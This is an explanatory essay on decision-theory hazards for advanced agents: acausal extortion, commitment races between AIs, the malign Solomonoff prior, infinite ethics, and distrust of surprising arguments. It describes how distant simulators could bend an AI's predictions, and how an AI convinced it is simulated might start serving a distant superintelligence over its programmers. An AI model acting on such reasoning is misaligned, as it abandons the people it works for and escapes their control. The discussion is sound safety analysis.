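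A LessWrong moderator wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* because about once a month a new user arrives frightened of such threats. The post argues that simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it would take something like a planet-sized brain. It also recommends thinking about something else, because studying acausal threats makes the danger worse if they are dangerous, and worrying about them is a waste of time if they aren't.

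### Better models and wider attention

The reassurance relies on people modeling distant agents poorly and being free to ignore them. If an agent can model others well but chooses not to, then a still equals b, and a threatener that foresees this has no reason to punish. But the agent also gives up the benefits of modeling others, such as the cooperation programs can achieve when they see each other's code.

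It may also be hard to stop an intelligent system from thinking about distant threateners. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. But a capable system would naturally consider them when asked, for example, why we see no sign of other civilizations. Its designers would have to block a line of thought that is useful for its other goals. One commenter argued that any AI with so much computing power would already be reasoning about how to think, so its designers should make sure that it can judge its own robustness. A reply to the comment said that an AI might be built to use only a fraction of its ability, and could then be at risk from a hostile mind it was simulating that didn't have the same limit.

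An agent that thinks about many distant minds but models them badly would resemble the frightened newcomers to LessWrong. It might give in to threateners who don't exist, though real ones would have no reason to punish it.

An agent that can model threateners well and consider many of them loses both protections. A commenter on the moderator's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once AI exists, because the argument against it would no longer apply.

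### Refusing threats but accepting trades

In 2010, Yudkowsky proposed accepting every beneficial acausal trade and ignoring every attempt at blackmail, a policy that doesn't rely on ignorance. This sets q to zero for threats. Bob then loses k by being a real punisher and gains nothing, however well Alice can read him. Sceptics about acausal threats think that this makes them unprofitable for everyone. A threatener that expects refusal has no reason to punish, and one that expects to be believed would rather bluff, so sensible victims won't believe it. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet formally proved that the policy works. The policy also wouldn't deter an agent that likes punishing people for its own sake, just as it doesn't deter a sincere mugger.

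The policy requires the agent to distinguish threats from trades. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 units of energy, of which the second can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they can't agree. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of what the two receive, which gives 50 to each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the first gets about 67 (two-thirds of 100) and the second about 33 (two-thirds of 50). If each system adopts the standard that favours it, they demand about 117 units between them, and each thinks its own demand is reasonable and the other's is extortion.

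In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AIs that have rewritten themselves to punish bullies but have different definitions of bullying. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war that neither wanted. A policy of refusing threats doesn't help them, because that policy starts the war.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo worries more broadly about agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat unless they fear for their reputation. When two of them play Chicken, in which drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

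An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, even if it acts later by the clock. Agents that have never met can learn about each other by reasoning. Adopting an updateless policy is like making a great many commitments at once, so there is pressure to do it early. But an agent that commits early has had less time to think about what it should commit to.

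*The Commitment Races problem* considers the objection that a superhuman agent would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo answers that two such agents would do better if both waited and learned more, but that each does better individually by committing sooner. He also considers the objection that costly fights are rare among people. He replies that an AI can make a devastating commitment by altering its code, and that others may find this commitment easier to believe. By contrast, a friend of his who threatened as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets couldn't have kept her word. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

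*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist such influence by making its own commitment before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew that claim. The post now says only that its solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands, like the 17 units above, from escalating into disaster.

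Andrew Critch gave a more hopeful account in 2023. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, he thinks agents would seldom deal with each other through simulations, which take a lot of computing power, and could instead use short proofs about what other agents would agree to. Working through these proofs would be rather like ordinary moral philosophy, because it would mean asking which simple principles alien minds are likely to want or respect. If he is right, an agent would mostly deal with widely shared norms and rarely face a lone blackmailer. But agents would still have to choose between two reasonable standards of fairness, and a norm can prevent a war only if both sides arrive at it before they commit. The moderator finds this account useful but doesn't consider the matter settled.

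### Simple universes that try to influence predictions

A distant agent might also try to change what its target believes. An agent that uses the Solomonoff prior gives some probability to every computable universe, some of which have inhabitants. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that these inhabitants could have the motive and the means to distort the agent's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

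The shortest program for a task may do it in a roundabout way. Xu invents a version of Python in which every character outside quotation marks has to be typed ten times. One command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so the shortest way to write nearly any program is to use that command and put the real program in quotes. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a camera will see might simulate another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. This would take an enormous amount of computing, but the Solomonoff prior depends only on a program's length.

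A short description may be enough to specify a universe with inhabitants. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading data from the grid might fit into 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

The inhabitants could work out that their universe is simple and therefore has some weight in the prior. They could then find a spot that a short program would read, such as a particular cell, and use it to output predictions about our world. If their predictions stayed accurate, the evidence would not rule out their program. When the agent faced an important decision, they could change the prediction to suit themselves.

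### Which program is shorter?

An honest program has to specify our laws of physics and the camera's location in the universe. Specifying the location takes many bits, because most of the possible locations are in empty space or inside stars. The simulators can ignore those and cover only the places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, concludes that the dispute depends on whether the simulators' laws of physics take more bits to describe than they save by narrowing the locations.

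Suppose data could come from any of 10⁴⁰ places in our universe, but people use the prior for important decisions in only 10¹² of them. Picking out one of the 10⁴⁰ places takes 133 bits and picking out one of the 10¹² takes 40, so the simulators save 93 bits. If describing their universe takes 128 bits, the honest program is 35 bits shorter than theirs and about 34 billion times as probable. If another programming language described their universe in 80 bits, their program would be 13 bits shorter than the honest one and about 8,000 times as probable. Nobody knows the real figures. Xu thinks the simulators could improve their chances by concentrating on agents whose programming language happens to favour them.

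Neth's program that switches from zeros to ones is longer than one that prints only zeros, but Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that is always honest. The cheating program contains only the simple laws of a universe, and the inhabitants who evolve there decide to cheat, so the program needs no instruction to do so.

Even if different universes push the predictions in different directions, they may not cancel out. A universe that takes ten fewer bits to describe has about 1,000 times as much weight, so a single simple universe could dominate. Another objection is that life takes a long time to evolve, so the inhabitants would arrive too late to control the simplest outputs, such as a cell's state from the first moment onwards. Christiano answers that the honest program also has to start reading at a particular late moment, when the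 camera is switched on. A better objection is that computers can't do anything else while they simulate other worlds. Xu replies that the same work might influence many universes, but this assumes that the inhabitants care a great deal about worlds they will never see.

*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, objects instead that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate someone using a practical substitute, which would favour programs that run quickly and so penalize one that has to run an entire universe before it predicts anything. The beings therefore can't work out how to use their influence over the Solomonoff prior, and they have no influence over the substitute they can understand. One reply is that they may not need a simulation,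 just as an expert advising a government can guess which signals will win its trust without building a copy of it. Nostalgebraist doubts that such approximate knowledge would be enough.

### Where the dispute stands

Wyeth used to think that the Solomonoff prior was a model of good reasoning, so if it gave serious weight to a simulation hypothesis, we should too. He now thinks it has a real flaw. A predictor that uses this prior doesn't treat itself as part of the world, so it doesn't expect to be running on a computer. It therefore assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than a random dust cloud, and it may give too much weight to hypotheses that explain why they do. Wyeth compares this to concluding that God exists because you were so unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock.

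He still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes, and might have to coordinate with rivals. The hypothesis also loses probability each time an important moment passes without interference. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, argues that the simulators could avoid this loss by stopping each simulation after they interfere, then starting a new one from our actual history.

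A policy of refusing threats offers less protection here, because a manipulated prediction doesn't look like a threat to the agent. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter suggested that an agent could refuse to act as the simulators want, which would remove their reason for simulating it. Another objected that the agent has to rely on its beliefs to recognize the manipulation, and the simulators may have shaped those beliefs.

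The question remains open. LessWrong's list *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, includes ten posts on the subject since 2018. One of them accepts that the prior is malign but calls this "not a big deal" in its title.

### Predictors that suspect a simulation

A similar attack might work on an agent that doesn't use the Solomonoff prior. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a system built to do what its programmers want, where "programmers" means whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If a distant superintelligence ran many copies of this system, the system might conclude that it was probably one of them. It would then believe that the superintelligence caused its keystrokes, and might start to serve it. The superintelligence doesn't have to run the copies if it can get the system to expect them. As with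 Roko's basilisk, the harm comes from the system's model of a distant mind. Yudkowsky suggests giving such a system an off switch that works regardless of what the system believes about its surroundings.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest machine that predicts the results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight some aliens or surrender to them. Fighting would work out better, but the machine concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by beings who share the aliens' values and will reward surrender, so it predicts that the president will be happier if humanity surrenders.

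Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by its stakes as well as its probability. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real decision, and that the real one affects a trillion lives while a simulated one affects a thousand. The decision has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being real, but that possibility has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × 10¹², or a million lives, compared with about a thousand for the simulations. The machine should therefore advise humanity as if the aliens were real.

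This is the same arithmetic that the mugger uses. An agent that ignores small probabilities can't rely on it once there are enough simulations to push the probability of being in the real world below its threshold. A ceiling on utility would also weaken it. An agent that sets no limit on the stakes can use it, but might then be persuaded that the simulators control something even bigger.

People are in little danger from this because they don't weigh universes by the length of their programs, and most never consider the hypotheses involved. Even those who do rarely act on them. One commenter on Xu's post was confident that no argument of this kind could persuade him to stab a family member, because the person in front of him would count for more than an abstract chain of reasoning. He also found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of such an argument.

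Practical AI predictors fall somewhere in between. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) directly compares language models to Solomonoff induction, but a language model does limited computing for each word and can't simulate a universe to predict the next one. Penalizing slow programs should also help. If each doubling of running time adds a one-bit penalty, a program that takes 10¹²⁰ steps is penalized by about 400 bits, far more than the 93 that the simulators saved in the example above. This defence is incomplete because a fast program can still search for and run another program that has goals of its own. Xu reports that Christiano applies much the same argument to neural networks, but accepts that it may not matter in the real world. Matolcsi expects more ordinary problems with such machines to matter first.

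A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the danger is more general. On this view, a predictor is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and can reason about which civilizations are likely to exist and what they want, even if it doesn't simulate them. Today's systems may be safe mainly because they can't yet do that reasoning well, in which case they will become less safe as they improve. The commenter who wouldn't stab his family suggested building an AI that stops and asks its supervisors when its motives conflict. The reviewer replied that an AI that stopped for every slight conflict would never do anything, and that one that ignored slight conflicts could still be manipulated. It might be so sure it was in a simulation that it dismissed its remaining doubts as too slight to stop for.

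## Can infinite worlds be ignored because we affect only a finite part of them?

Distant civilizations can matter to an agent even if they never threaten or simulate anyone. An agent that wants to maximize total welfare has to count their people, and if there are infinitely many of them, it faces infinitarian paralysis. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that this paralysis "should count as a reductio by everyone's standards", meaning that we should reject any theory that leads to it.

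Few people feel paralysed by the possibility of infinite worlds. We can affect only a tiny part of the universe, so we compare what our choices would change and ignore the rest. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith borrows the philosopher William MacAskill's image of a drop in a bucket, where the size of the drop matters and the size of the bucket doesn't.

### Adding up the differences

In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan turned this idea into a rule. Suppose a region starts at some point and expands evenly in all directions, and one world's lead is how much better it is than the other inside that region. The first world is better if there is some positive number k such that, wherever the region starts, the first world's lead eventually stays above k. Philosophers call rules of this kind expansionism. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* ranks expansionism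 first among the proposed repairs.

Suppose infinitely many towns lie along an endless road. One act saves five people in the first town, while another saves one person there and two in the second town. Nothing else differs. Town by town, the first act's advantage in lives saved is

+4, −2, 0, 0, 0, …

Once the region includes both towns, the running total is 2, and it stays at 2 however far the region grows. The first act is therefore better, no matter how good or bad the other towns are.

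The rule works because it keeps track of which town is which. It therefore gives up the principle that two worlds are equal whenever we can pair off their lives at equal welfare. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinite time*, gives an example in which each number is the welfare in one period of history:

1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The upper history is better in the first period and equal in every other, but the two histories come out equal if we pair each 1 in one with a 1 in the other, and each 0 with a 0. *Infinite Utilitarianism* points out that this conflict never arises in finite worlds.

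We also have to decide whether to track places or people. Carlsmith imagines a room whose occupants live there one after another forever. Each could live 100 happy years or 1,000 slightly less happy ones. The longer life is better overall for every occupant, but the room is less happy at every moment. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, argues that tracking people leaves many realistic choices without an answer, and defends tracking regions of space and time.

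Expansionism also has an odd consequence. Suppose infinitely many happy planets lie along a line, and an agent could pull them all an inch closer together. Any large enough region would then contain more happy planets than before, and the surplus would grow with the size of the region. Expansionism would favour moving the planets even if this also created a million planets of torture, although nobody on the happy planets would notice the move. A person who can affect only a few towns never has this option.

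### Effects that never end

The remedy is simplest when the differences stop. Suppose instead that an act affects an endless series of future colonies. It adds one year of happy life in the first, takes away half a year in the second, adds a third of a year in the third, and so on. Added in that order, the effects come to

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 years,

so the act does some good. Now count one gain, then five losses, then the next gain, then the next five losses:

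(1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 − 1/10) + (1/3 − 1/12 − 1/14 − 1/16 − 1/18 − 1/20) + … = ln 2 − ½ ln 5 ≈ −0.11 years

Both sums include every gain and every loss exactly once, but according to the second sum, the act does harm. The gains add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so we can get any total we like by changing the order in which we count them. Lee, in *A Puzzle about Sums*, finds it very hard to believe that a real quantity, such as the weight of a collection of items, could depend on the order of counting.

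If one sum lists the colonies by founding date and another lists them by distance from Earth, the agent needs a reason to prefer one order to the other. Ordering by date is itself unreliable, because under relativity observers who move differently can disagree about which of two distant events came first. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* treats this as a further problem about as severe as the original one. A person who looks only fifty years ahead avoids the question of order, because a finite list of effects has the same total in any order.

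### Chaos

In a talk to effective altruists, Hayden Wilkinson argued that even trivial acts have effects that never end. Delaying a couple by a second on their way home may lead them to conceive a different child, whose descendants will also be different people. If you save a person, their walking about also slightly changes the pull of the other planets on the Earth. This typically moves the Earth by about a metre after 170 million years, and by about a billion kilometres after 300 million years.

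Wilkinson models a choice between saving five people and saving one. Saving five starts four lives ahead, but an endless series of random effects follows, each as likely to favour one act as the other. The running total of the difference therefore keeps returning to zero. A rule that prefers an act only if it eventually stays ahead can't rank the two, because neither does.

He proposes looking at the area under the graph of the running total. The first act is better if this area grows without limit above zero, and the second is better if it grows without limit below zero. He says that one or the other must happen, but this appears to be wrong for a coin-tossing walk. Shuffling the first few tosses can't change which way the area finally goes, so by a theorem of probability each outcome has a chance of either 0 or 1. The two outcomes are equally likely by symmetry, and they can't both be certain,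 so neither happens and the area keeps changing sign too. The four extra lives are too few to change this.

A better method, which is very close to what people already do, is to compare the expected welfare at each place instead of the welfare that actually results. According to *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson, 2020), Frank Arntzenius, Bostrom and Christopher Meacham each proposed this. The later effects are as likely to be good as bad, so the expected differences are 4, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and saving five people comes out ahead by four lives.

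But it works only if the later expected differences are exactly zero. A person can treat them as zero because she has no idea which act they favour. Suppose a better forecaster calculates that saving the five will cause an average of 10⁻³⁰ extra deaths per century for ever. After 4 × 10³⁰ centuries, those expected deaths outweigh the four lives. The hurricane that might follow from helping an old woman across the road could do only limited harm, whereas the total harm here has no limit because the effects never end, even though none is very large. If the forecast favours different acts in different centuries, the agent may also face a series like the one for the colonies.

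*Chaos, add infinitum* notes that philosophers have solutions to chaos and to infinity taken separately. A person doesn't need to solve either problem, because she can't forecast well enough to find the imbalance.

### Infinitely many copies

Suppose you can spend $5,000 on saving a stranger's life or on a family holiday. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many people very like you may face the same choice, and your donating is strong evidence that they donate too. Under the evidential rule, you are then choosing between infinitely many lives and infinitely many holidays, and the difference between two infinite totals is undefined.

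Expansionism, which compares worlds by adding up value over a growing region, can rank donating above taking a holiday. If a life is worth 1,000 holidays, each donor who saves a life instead of taking a holiday adds the equivalent of 999 holidays, so the total keeps rising as the region grows. Carlsmith considers the hope that everything works out this normally, and that you should therefore just make your own surroundings as good as you can. He doubts it, because your decisions may also be correlated with those of beings very different from you.

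For some superhuman agents that can affect infinitely many places, whether a decision does more good than harm could depend on the order in which we count its effects. Suppose a decision saves three lives in each of infinitely many places and causes one death in each of infinitely many others. If we alternate between helpful and harmful places, the total rises by two with every pair. If we count four harmful places for every helpful one, the total falls by one with every five places. We could fix the order by counting outward from a point, but the result would then depend on how the places happen to be spaced.

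An agent can face this problem even if others can't copy it, since even people have counterparts in an infinite universe. Most people avoid the problem because they count only what they cause or because it never occurs to them. An agent that divides its confidence between decision theories can't avoid it so easily. Even if it gives the evidential rule only a 1% chance of being correct, 1% of a total that grows without limit will eventually exceed any finite amount it could cause.

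### Physics with no limit on reach

An agent that counts only what it causes still relies on current physics to keep its influence finite. Carlsmith thinks that causing infinitely much would take new science, such as a way to create new universes or to build computers that can complete infinitely many steps. One commenter on the essay replied that changes in physics have more often added limits than removed them. He argued that people with limited time should ask for more than a non-zero possibility before they worry about having infinite influence. That is a good reason for a person to move on, but it is less useful to an agent that can consider the possibility with almost no time or effort.

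The agent could assign zero probability to any physics that would give it unlimited reach. But *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) points out that the agent would then have to accept a bet in which it wins a penny if unlimited reach is impossible and loses its life savings otherwise. Few people who say they are certain that unlimited reach is impossible would take this bet.

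Any nonzero probability of affecting an infinite amount of value can outweigh all finite considerations. Carlsmith imagines a finite world in which everyone is miserable. A blue button is certain to create a utopia that lasts for trillions of years. A red button has a one in Graham's number chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever, and Graham's number is far larger even than 3^^^^3. An expected utility maximizer that gives an eternal utopia infinite value presses red, because only that button has infinite expected value. It would still press red if doing so also tortured a vast number of kittens, or if the possible reward were just one barely conscious, slightly happy lizard floating through space forever.

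Beckstead shows that an agent willing to take finite long shots must also be willing to take infinite ones. Suppose that for any number of years, n, and any probability, p, however small, the agent would give up n certain years of happy life for probability p of some much larger number, k. Living for ever is better than living for k years, so probability p of living for ever is better than probability p of living for k years. It must therefore also be better than n certain years.

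Nearly every act may have some chance of an infinite result, and so infinite expected value. Beckstead finds it implausible that all such acts are equally good, because going to heaven for certain is obviously better than a one-in-a-million chance of it. The agent could instead choose the act that most increases the chance of an infinite good minus the chance of an infinite evil. A person usually can't tell which act that is and falls back on finite considerations, but a more precise agent would find some tiny difference and act on it.

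This rule also gives bad results when an outcome contains both infinite good and infinite evil. In one of Carlsmith's examples, infinitely many people live in bliss forever, but each once gets a speck of dust in the eye. The specks add up to infinite pain, so the outcome counts as mixed. A world in which infinitely many people suffer eternal torture but each once licks a lollipop also counts as mixed. Under the rule, the agent would swap the bliss for the torture to get a one-in-Graham's-number chance of the lizard.

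### Shorter addresses count for more

Another reply gives people different weights that add up to a finite number. This idea is usually inspired by UDASSA, a theory that says you should think you are more likely to be a particular observer if a shorter program can pick that observer out. Some supporters of UDASSA apply the same weights to welfare.

Imagine an endless corridor of numbered rooms with one person in each. Suppose it takes one bit to specify room 1, three bits each for rooms 2 and 3, five bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. If each extra bit halves a room's weight, the weights are 1/2 for room 1, 1/8 each for the next two and 1/32 each for the next four. Adding them group by group gives

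1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If everyone has a welfare of 1, the weighted total is 1, and raising everyone to 2 doubles it. Paralysis and the dependence on order both disappear, as long as there is a limit to how good or bad any one life can be. Without that limit, welfare could grow as fast as the weights shrink, and the total would be infinite again.

Weighting people this way has serious drawbacks. In an example adapted from one of Carlsmith's objections, the people in the first three rooms are happy, at +1, and everyone else is miserable, at −1. The happy people have a combined weight of 3/4 and the infinitely many miserable people have 1/4, so the corridor scores +1/2. Moving one happy person from room 4 to an empty room 1 would make her happiness count 16 times as much, even if nobody else existed. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, as they do under the Solomonoff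 prior.

People could adopt this theory without much harm, because they don't know anyone's address and can't do much to change it. An agent that could build minds wherever it liked would have a reason to spend resources putting happy minds at short addresses and unhappy minds at long ones.

### Ceilings and gaps

A ceiling on utility also keeps infinite stakes from dominating the agent's decisions, but it brings back paralysis, because lives that the agent can't affect may already have pushed utility to the ceiling. Beckstead notes that the universe's value is already at or near the ceiling if the welfare of infinitely many civilizations adds up to plus infinity, and at or near the floor if it adds up to minus infinity.

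We could apply the ceiling only to what we control. Beckstead warns against using current physics to draw this boundary, since it would be "pretty embarrassing" to exclude distant events and then discover a technology that affects them. He also notes that under evidential decision theory, an agent's infinitely many counterparts may count as under its control. In that case, restricting the ceiling to what the agent controls doesn't make the total finite.

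A more modest reply is to accept that some infinite worlds can't be ranked, but there are troublingly many of these. In his talk, Wilkinson adapts an argument by the philosopher Amanda Askell. Suppose worlds A and B have entirely different populations, and each contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many neutral ones. Improving half of A's neutral lives gives A+, which is better than A. Making half of B's good lives neutral gives B−, which is worse than B.

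If A were at least as good as B, then A+ would be better than B−. But B− and A+ also have entirely different populations, each with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many neutral ones. If it doesn't matter who has which life, or where, then B− must compare with A+ as A compares with B. So B− would be at least as good as A+, a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that B can't be at least as good as A. Wilkinson extends this to any realistic choice with chaotic effects, since nearly every act changes who will exist. He concludes that we must either let position in space and time matter or give up our reasons for making the world better.

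An agent with gaps in its ranking can also lose money. It would pay $1 to exchange A for A+. It has no objection to swapping A+ for B, or B for A, since it can't rank either pair. After all three trades it has A again and is a dollar poorer. Carlsmith gives a similar example and thinks that any way of avoiding the loss looks arbitrary. People won't face such choices between universes, but an agent able to create universes might.

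### Setting infinities aside

With no good theory available, Beckstead recommends using different theories in different situations. He would maximize expected value without a ceiling when the stakes are finite, but use a theory with a ceiling to choose between finite and infinite stakes, because it at least gives sensible answers there. He accepts that the two theories are inconsistent, but notes that scientists have often worked with inconsistent theories. Physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade despite its contradictions, and mathematicians kept using Georg Cantor's set theory after finding paradoxes in it.

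He explains that they avoided disaster because people can be careful not to reason their way into nonsense, "even if an unsophisticated automated reasoning machine could not". In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that drew every valid conclusion from both theories could justify any act. People stop when a conclusion looks absurd. Beckstead similarly argues that money pumps rarely hurt people because they notice what is happening and refuse the next trade.

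A more sophisticated machine could also be careful, but it would need some way to decide when to switch theories. If it followed a fixed rule, an adversary could search for the boundary, just as one could search for the threshold below which a program ignores probabilities. To rely on judgment instead, the machine would have to recognize when a theory is being applied to cases it can't handle. Beckstead defends his strategy as the best available for beings with our limitations, and expects that "more rational versions of us would not use it".

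*Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002) reaches a related conclusion, that utilitarians should bypass the debate. Carlsmith is less comfortable ignoring the problem. He repeats Bostrom's warning that someone who rules out infinities would have to keep insisting that the universe is finite even as evidence to the contrary grew.

### Leaving it to successors

Beckstead and Carlsmith also suggest leaving the question to wiser successors. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about a device like the telephone and wants people to have such devices one day. Drawing up designs would be a waste of time. That person would do better to become a teacher, or to oppose political and religious threats to science, and let later generations work out the details. Similarly, if infinite good is possible, our descendants will be far better placed to achieve it, so we should help them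 to survive and flourish. Beckstead thinks we should do this for finite reasons too.

The analogy holds only if the successors want what we would want. People in every century would like to talk to distant friends, but a successor with different values might use its greater knowledge to create an infinite amount of something we don't care about.

Suppose, though, that we have left the question to a superhuman successor with good values. It may leave the question to a still wiser successor, which could be sensible for a while. But if every successor does the same, none of them ever acts, just as an agent that earns more the later it presses a button may keep waiting and never press it.

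Greater intelligence will settle some of our questions. The successor may learn whether the universe is infinite, what its own influence can reach, and which decision theory is right. Carlsmith expects it to understand all the mathematics it needs and perhaps to rethink the whole subject in terms we couldn't follow. He doesn't expect it to decide that infinities are tricky and ignore them. But intelligence can't make contradictory principles consistent. If the successor still accepts that helping infinitely many people and harming nobody makes a world better, it will have to give up the idea that it never matters who has which life.

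An agent also cannot count on evidence to end its obsession with infinite outcomes. Beckstead describes descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite good is impossible. They can use their resources to build a finite utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite good. If any chance of an infinite good outweighs every finite good, they will keep looking. Each failure makes success less likely but never reduces its probability to zero, so they never build the utopia.

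Superhuman agents can't leave this problem to their successors, because they have no reason to expect that anyone better placed will come after them. They could use Beckstead's fallback, a theory that limits how much value a world can have, and build the utopia. But if the universe already contains infinitely many happy civilizations, the utopia would add almost nothing to the universe's value under that theory. To have a reason to build it, they would have to count only what they can affect, as people do now. Even then, they would still give some probability to being able to affect an infinite amount.

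## Should an agent distrust its own surprising conclusions?

Beckstead was willing to use two inconsistent theories because he trusted people to stop when an argument reached an absurd conclusion. Stopping there is the most general remedy people have. It works against the mugger, Roko's basilisk and infinitarian paralysis without anyone having to find the faulty step. People who use it assume that a mistake somewhere in the argument is more likely than the conclusion being true.

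### Convincing arguments for false claims

A friend of the blogger Scott Alexander complained that he couldn't hire people with "the basic skill of believing arguments", meaning people who would accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if it was unpopular or inconvenient. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander defends people who lack this skill. He had read crank histories of the ancient world and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments in that field and should keep believing the experts whatever he read.

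Being convinced is evidence only if arguments for true claims convince you more often than arguments for false ones. If a layman finds 90% of the arguments convincing in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and he learns nothing from being convinced. An agent that is also convinced by 90% of arguments for true claims, but by only one in 1,000 for false ones, has a ratio of 900 and would be foolish to ignore arguments as Alexander does. But if it initially gave a claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, a convincing argument should raise that to only about 1 in 1,100.

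The ratio also depends on who supplies the arguments. A persuader who tries thousands of arguments on a copy of the agent will present only those that convince the copy, so the ratio falls back towards 1.

### Limiting the weight of one argument

After using a formula to discount large estimates, Karnofsky described a less mathematical method, cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He contrasts it with sequence thinking, which means making a best guess at each step of one model and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of each according to its robustness, which is roughly the odds that it would survive more information, more perspectives and more intelligence. Under this method, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global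 poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

In one of his examples, a sequence thinker compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonize space. To allow for various doubts, she cuts her estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which together divide it by 8,000. The space charity still comes out ahead because the initial stakes were so large.

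A single bad guess can also ruin a long chain of reasoning. If ten steps each have a 70% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 2.8% chance of being right. If the chance for one of those steps should have been 1 in 100,000, that 2.8% is 70,000 times too high.

Karnofsky compares the sequence thinker to someone who knows she is drunk and has just thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height. She should refuse to jump, whatever she calculates. If she tried to correct the calculation for her drunkenness, she would have to guess the correction with the same impaired mind. He concedes that the comparison fits less well the more rational you think you are relative to other people, though it is easy to overrate yourself.

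To stop the mugger, this limit has to be applied outside the expected utility calculation, because inside it 3^^^^3 lives would outweigh any ordinary doubt about his argument. Cluster thinking gives the whole argument little influence, so the number of lives hardly matters. In effect, this caps the influence of an argument instead of capping utility, and it is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

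The method also assumes that there are only a few perspectives to weigh. An agent that can compose a million slightly different arguments for paying could give each one a tiny weight and still find that together they outweigh everything else. It would have to recognize that they share the same flaws. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for a similar problem with panels of judges. If the biases of k judges have a correlation of r, the panel removes bias only as well as

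k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 do the work of 1.1. Meanwhile their random errors average out to 29% of one judge's, so the panel agrees with itself more closely while staying almost as biased. For exact copies r is 1, and a trillion of them correct a shared bias no better than one does.

### A tool that breaks

Beckstead and Thomas showed that every theory of the devil's tickets is reckless, timid or non-transitive. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adds a fourth possibility: we could stop using formal theories for such cases. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that decision theory is a model of rational choice, not the standard for it. Like Beckstead, he points to physicists, who use both quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them. He thinks we may ignore what decision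 theory recommends below some level of probability, but he gives no exact level because he doesn't think a precise boundary exists.

Richard Chappell objected in the comments that informality doesn't help, because if you have a disposition about each of the devil's offers, your dispositions are reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not you wrote them down as a theory. Schwitzgebel replied that he need not commit in advance, because if the devil turned up with such tickets, it would upset so many of his assumptions that he can't know how he would react.

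This reply is harder to make for a program, because anyone with a copy could run it through all 50,000 offers and see where it stops. Its dispositions already exist, even if its designers never chose them, so Chappell's objection applies in full. Schwitzgebel may still be right that decision theory isn't the standard of rationality for machines either, but whoever builds the machine will have determined, deliberately or by accident, what it does where the theory fails.

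### Rules for corrupted judgement

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* applies the same remedy to morality. He argues that evolution has made people sincerely believe they should take power for everyone's good, because ancestors who believed this and took power left more descendants. The impression that seizing power would be good for the tribe is therefore poor evidence that it would be. He concludes that people should follow the rule of not cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe".

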